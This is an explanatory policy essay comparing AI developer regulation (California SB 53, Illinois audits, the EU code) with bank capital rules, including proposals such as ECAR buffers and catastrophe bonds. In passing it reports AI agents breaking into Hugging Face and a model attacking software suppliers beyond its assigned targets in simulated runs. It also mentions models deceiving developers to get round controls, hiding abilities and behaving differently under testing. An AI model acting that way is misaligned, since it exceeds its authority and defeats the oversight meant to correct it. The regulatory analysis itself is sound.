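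The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the company's own framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, says these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Separate safeguards deal with misuse by people who want the model's help with an attack.

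OpenAI did not claim to have applied the disputed safeguards. It argued that they were unnecessary, in three steps:

1. The framework's wording was ambiguous.
2. The system card had clarified it. The safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts.

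The second step is the weakest. According to Nolan's description of the framework, the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, and the extra condition appeared only in the document that accompanied the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. If it was ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and given its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires.

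Neither side has a decisive argument on autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, but a model can do that and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. SB 53 has no rule for who bears the burden of proof in such a case, whereas in the yellow zone of the Basel backtest, the bank had to show that its model was sound.

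An honest misreading of its framework might not protect OpenAI. SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

OpenAI's better defence is its own caution. If it was unsure the model had reached High and chose the stricter rating anyway, a fine for not applying every High safeguard would punish it for being cautious. Other developers might then wait for firmer evidence before giving a model a high rating.

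OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court had examined the allegation when Nolan reported the dispute. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

OpenAI and Anthropic now have legal compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies, so it is unclear which document a court would enforce. A company could put cautious, general wording in the legal document and keep its more demanding promises in the voluntary one. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might find that the voluntary policy is also a framework under the law.

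### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving the model to outside evaluators does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, even to help build the next one, without publishing anything about it.

SB 53 does require the framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". The law does not define that phrase, so a company where 50 researchers run a model day and night to design its successor could argue that the use is not extensive because most of its staff never use the model.

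Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that other schedule and informs the office, whereas in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

Companies use powerful models internally before release. Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston both thought an internally deployed OpenAI model had met the definition of "Critical" for hacking in OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards before development can continue. If they were right, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and SB 53 would apply even though the model was not on the market. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but that does not prove the July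 model was Critical too.

The break-in also shows how narrow the duty to report incidents is. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage could fit only the fourth kind, and only if the agents deceived OpenAI. Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

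None of this is evidence that a company kept a model internal to avoid SB 53. Developers have other reasons to use a model before they sell it, such as testing it or speeding up their own research. In the EU, a model used only internally may also fall outside the AI Act, but the code asks signatories that intend to put a model on the market to assess it throughout its development.

### Thresholds set by training compute

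Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. However, it is an imperfect guide to those abilities. For example, a model can improve by spending longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

The three states count later training as well as the first run. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The result is less clear for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. A small model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may have learned many of the large model's abilities. The state laws don't mention the large model's training, so the small model is well under the American threshold unless a court adds those operations. It is above the EU's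 threshold either way.

The revenue test also lets a new company with $10 billion from investors and no sales train a frontier model without writing a framework. The company must still publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

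California's legislature recognized part of the problem in its findings, which also appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). It accepted that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

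These gaps follow from the wording of the laws. Neither the Midas Project nor Calvin accused OpenAI of keeping a model below a compute threshold, and a company would give up a lot by training a weaker model just to avoid a $1 million fine. Models are more likely to fall below the threshold through distillation, because developers already have a commercial reason to make small models that are cheap to run.

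### Who checks the developer

An outside check can correct a developer's judgement only if the checker sees enough and someone can act on the result.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All material reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general may sue |
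| California's SB 813 | The company under assessment may pay | That company | By agreement | No automatic consequence |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | Developer, unless they agree otherwise | Developer | Enough to test the model properly | The Commission can demand changes or restrict the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Developer decides whether to take part | By agreement | The institute can warn but not block |
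| Embedded evaluators | No binding rule | No binding rule | By agreement | No legal consequence |
| White House accord | No binding rule | No binding rule | By agreement | No legal consequence |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, a date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the requirement. In Illinois, Didech, a sponsor, said small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work.

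The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to avoid a harsh report.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers clarified the rules on confidential material, the auditor's qualifications and the content of the audit after several parties raised concerns, including Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits. Some restrictions are sensible, since a leaked document could help someone steal a model. But the developer may also redact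 the report before the state's emergency agency and attorney general see it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. Developer B in the earlier example would therefore pass. A finding of non-compliance does not itself stop a release, and the attorney general would have to bring a case. By contrast, the European Central Bank could immediately limit how a bank used a faulty model.

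California enacted a voluntary audit scheme in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI risks, and to develop procedures for removing an organisation's designation, for example over a conflict of interest (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire these organisations. A developer that does can use the audit as evidence if someone sues it over harm, but a court need not accept the audit as proof that the developer was careful.

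A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could help developers find a qualified auditor, but it does not require them to give one access to their models. State Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was unable or unwilling to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

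The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model and its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The outside evaluators that the code calls for are a weaker check, because a signatory can do without them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators in time and found none suitable.

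Government institutes may depend on developers for access, though not for fees. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model with the filters against hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets without being asked. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The institute's results appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing a version with safeguards. Britain has no law that lets the institute block a release.

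Also in September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. On-site evaluators could follow a model while the company was still using it only internally, a period that an annual audit might miss. But a company may withhold some of the evaluators' evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's. Since the promises are voluntary, either company can narrow the access or end it.

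On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It also gives the government no power to fine a company or delay its next model if an auditor finds that the company ignored its own controls.

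## Proposals to apply bank capital rules to AI developers

The AI laws have no equivalent of banks' risk weights to set how much more protection a more dangerous model needs. Several writers have proposed filling this gap with tools from finance, and the most detailed plan copies the output floor. But a floor needs a standard measure of risk, and AI does not yet have one that both developers and regulators trust.

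### Mehta's three measures

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes requirements for models that developers use internally, where existing rules are weakest. He calls these requirements "buffers", like banks' capital buffers, but they are precautions rather than money. A developer might have to isolate a model from networks, restrict its tools, delay giving it to more users or pay for independent audits. Three measures determine the size of a model's buffer.

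Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much harm a model could spread if it acted against its developer's intentions. It corresponds to a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the formula is ECAR = C × A × R.

- C is the number of computing operations that went into training the model.
- A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far.
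- R is the model's reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Here 1 is the most widely deployed model.

Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a very powerful model with no outside connections would score almost zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and has full access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

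A and R are measured against the rest of the industry, so a model's ECAR can fall even though the model is as dangerous as before. If a rival builds a model twice as autonomous as any before it, an unchanged model's A falls by half, and so does its ECAR. Mehta thinks a moving scale suits a system meant to watch the whole industry. He would also tighten everyone's requirements when capabilities rise quickly, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. This tightening would have to outweigh the fall in ECAR caused by the moving scale.

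### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, an invented research agent that about 400 of a developer's researchers use. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code on its own, so A is 0.70. It can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so R is 0.15. Multiplying the training operations by A and R gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

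The developer has disclosed only some of the model's tool access, so A could be from 0.55 to 0.85, and Mehta puts R between 0.10 and 0.25. He uses the top of each range, which raises ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the developer's incomplete disclosure puts Model X in that tier.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
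| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside team hired by the developer | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours, and it scores 0.62 because its safe behaviour weakens during long tasks. The developer must therefore cut most of its network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Outside experts must also evaluate the model before the developer can ask for a lower tier.

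All the thresholds and weights are illustrative, but they show how the scheme would encourage a developer in a hurry to give outside testers access. The developer's own team would have to work about 1,370 more hours to make up the missing 412, while a government institute with full access would need only 412. However, the scheme measures effort rather than results, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer.

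### The answer to gaming

At the bottom of both ranges, Model X's ECAR would be only 1.65 × 10²⁵. Two judgements can therefore change the result almost fourfold. Mehta regards gaming of the measures as the most important structural weakness of his plan, and compares it directly to banks choosing favourable assumptions for their models. He proposes three defences:

1. Standard tables would set out how to assign A and R, so that any trained evaluator would reach the same values. The resulting figure would act as a floor.
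2. Developers would disclose both their own ECAR and the standard one, so that everyone could see the gap.
3. Outside auditors could check the factors, with penalties for material misreporting.

Mehta leaves the tables to a future trial at one developer and does not specify how far a developer's figure may fall below the standard one. If the standard figure for Model X were 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the floor were 72.5%, as in Basel III, the developer could report 4.6 × 10²⁵ and avoid the strictest tier. A percentage floor works less well with tiers than with capital, because a small change in the reported figure near a tier boundary can remove a whole set of precautions.

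Mehta also argues that developers could not gain by skipping tests, since too few hours of testing or a low robustness score would raise the requirements. This addresses too little testing, but not tests that are too easy. Models can also behave differently during testing, so a high robustness score may overstate how safely they behave in use.

### Reserves and catastrophe bonds

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, made a more literal proposal in a 2026 forum post. Developers would hold reserves equal to a percentage of what they earn from a model's output. The percentages he gives are illustrative.

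| Type of model | Reserve | On revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, with more than 80% of its output formally verified | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
| General model that has passed standard tests and outside attacks | 5–10% | $500 million–$1 billion |
| Very capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

Chatwell hopes that developers would make their models safer to reach a cheaper tier, but the saving may be too small to persuade them. On $10 billion of revenue, moving from a 20% reserve to 10% would free $1 billion. If holding that money costs an extra five percentage points a year, as in the estimate for bank conduits, the developer would save $50 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue. A model used only internally earns no such revenue, so it would need no reserve.

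One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while people worried about AI mainly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. AI companies do not lend money, so their failure would not spread in the same way. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is probably the only means policymakers have of pressuring companies. He preferred reserves to fines because companies would be unlikely to set money aside for fines in advance.

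*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that capital requirements, bonds and insurance all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is catastrophic enough. It calls for licensing and independent tests before release, with financial backstops as an addition.

Bank capital also discourages risk by giving shareholders more to lose. A reserve of a few billion dollars would add little to what shareholders already have at stake in a company like Anthropic, which sought a valuation near $2 trillion, according to the same article.

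AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a shell company, and the developer pays them each year for taking the risk. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the damage. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount for uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10–14% a year.

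If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover $350–500 million. That is less than California's legal threshold for a catastrophic incident, which is $1 billion in damage, but the article predicts that the market will grow.

### Supervision borrowed from finance and other industries

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines, and finds that all five combine estimates of probability with fixed tests. Banks rely mainly on estimates such as VaR, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a specified recession. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy does not accept probability estimates when it certifies submarines, because nobody can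 verify them.

Touzet and her co-authors suggest that AI developers estimate the likelihood and size of possible harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a preset limit. This is close to the internal ratings-based approach in banking, and it would give developers a similar reason to keep their estimates low. Touzet and her co-authors therefore also want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They admit that such guarantees are not possible with current AI, because developers do not fully understand how their models work and cannot list every way the models might fail.

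In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan looked at nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where governments usually define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet the standard. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Behrens and Özcan call AI practice an "inversion" of this, because developers define the acceptable risk themselves. Their survey of developers' frameworks ends in October 2024, before the state laws and the EU code, but developers still define the acceptable risk under both.

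The report mentions finance only as a warning, blaming the 2008 crisis partly on US regulators who trusted financial firms to assess their own risks. That description fits the SEC's programme for investment banks better than the fixed risk weights for loans at US commercial banks. Behrens and Özcan also point out that outside standards can fail, as when Boeing withheld critical information about a flight-control system from regulators before two crashes killed more than 300 people.

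Other writers want to copy the institutions that oversee finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a body that US brokers fund and the SEC oversees. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed a similar body for AI in April and Google adopted the structure in June. He says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also backed the idea.

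*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* summarizes a plan for an industry-funded body whose board would have a seat for each member company alongside independent directors. This funding would let the body pay market wages. The plan's defense against fears of industry control is that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. That may be true, but it does not show that a board that includes developers would choose strict thresholds. The Cato Institute would let accredited evaluators test models but have a federal agency make the final decision on blocking a release.

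In *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, prefers bank supervision as a model. He would place government examiners inside each developer to run stress tests. Staff would have to show that they could override or shut down an AI system in a scenario they had not seen before. Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes found risks and failed to act, as the SEC did at Bear Stearns. He would rotate chief examiners every three years (the OCC's limit is five) to keep them from growing too close to the company.

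### Where the comparison breaks down

A supervisor may doubt the risk weight a bank gives a loan, but can still check that the bank's loans add up to the total in its audited accounts. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such total. This weakens the case for self-assessment, because outsiders cannot check whether a developer has left something out. It also weakens the case for a floor, which needs a quantity that every developer counts in the same way. Training compute comes closest, but a floor based on compute alone would resemble Basel I's flat risk weight for companies. It would be hard to manipulate, but it would treat a harmless model like a dangerous one trained with the same amount of compute.

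The lack of observed losses is a greater problem. Behn and colleagues knew which borrowers had defaulted, so they could show that German banks' estimates were too low. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. A test may show that a model can help someone make a weapon, but not how many people would try or how far they would get.

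Regulators replaced some of banks' own estimates with standard values because data were scarce, and the same scarcity is a reason not to rely on AI developers' estimates. But bank regulators could use past losses at many banks to set standard values, while a standard value for AI would be largely a guess. A floor based on a bad guess could protect as little as one based on the pre-2007 risk weight for AAA mortgage securities.

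Banks also have creditors who assess the risk themselves, as Bear Stearns's bondholders did. AI developers' shareholders are a poor substitute for these creditors, because they can lose only what they invested and don't have to account for the harm to everyone else. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that market discipline is also weak because so few companies can build the most advanced models, and they want regulators to set safety standards.

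Without a market price, self-assessments lack an independent check, but the case for a floor is much the same because bank floors do not use market prices. Catastrophe bonds could provide a price for some of the risk, but the AI Frontiers proposal would link each developer's payment to an independent safety index, which would need standard measurements that do not yet exist.

A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash. Mehta notes that no equivalent rescue exists once a misaligned AI system has spread, so precautions have to work in advance. Underestimating the risk is therefore more dangerous than in banking. This supports a minimum that developers cannot lower with their own estimates, but it doesn't show how high that minimum should be.

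Of the differences between banking and AI, the speed of change most favours self-assessment. In 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy several times in less time than an average ECB inspection took. A regulator's standard table could be out of date before inspectors had finished applying it. A developer's own assessment also goes out of date, but the developer can redo it sooner. Mehta would base requirements on trends over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten them immediately after a dangerous test result.

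Mehta raises the objection that his measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could create false confidence. He replies that he is borrowing the purpose of bank rules rather than their exact form, and that exercises would test and correct the measures before anyone relied on them. This is a good defence of a trial, which is all he proposes at first. But he plans to record mostly how quickly and well people respond to an incident. Those results would not show whether a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous, and a binding floor would need some evidence of that.

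### Whether fixed thresholds are premature

Some critics doubt that regulators can write workable thresholds yet. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, since it might or might not cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. He finds it more practical to require tests before a developer uses a model to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria.

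The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as its training compute, may soon become outdated, and that a regulator might struggle to keep updating them. It favors regulating the large companies that build the models, as governments do in finance and insurance. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, cites slow federal rulemaking as a reason to prefer an industry body.

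These are good arguments against writing one test score into law, but they do not mean that developers must judge themselves. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits. Each operator must argue that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator decides case by case whether the argument is good enough, withholding or revoking a licence if necessary. AI regulators could do the same while tests are still changing, if they had enough experts and access to the models.

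Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would also set the limit on harm in law and leave officials to judge whether a particular model was likely to exceed it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
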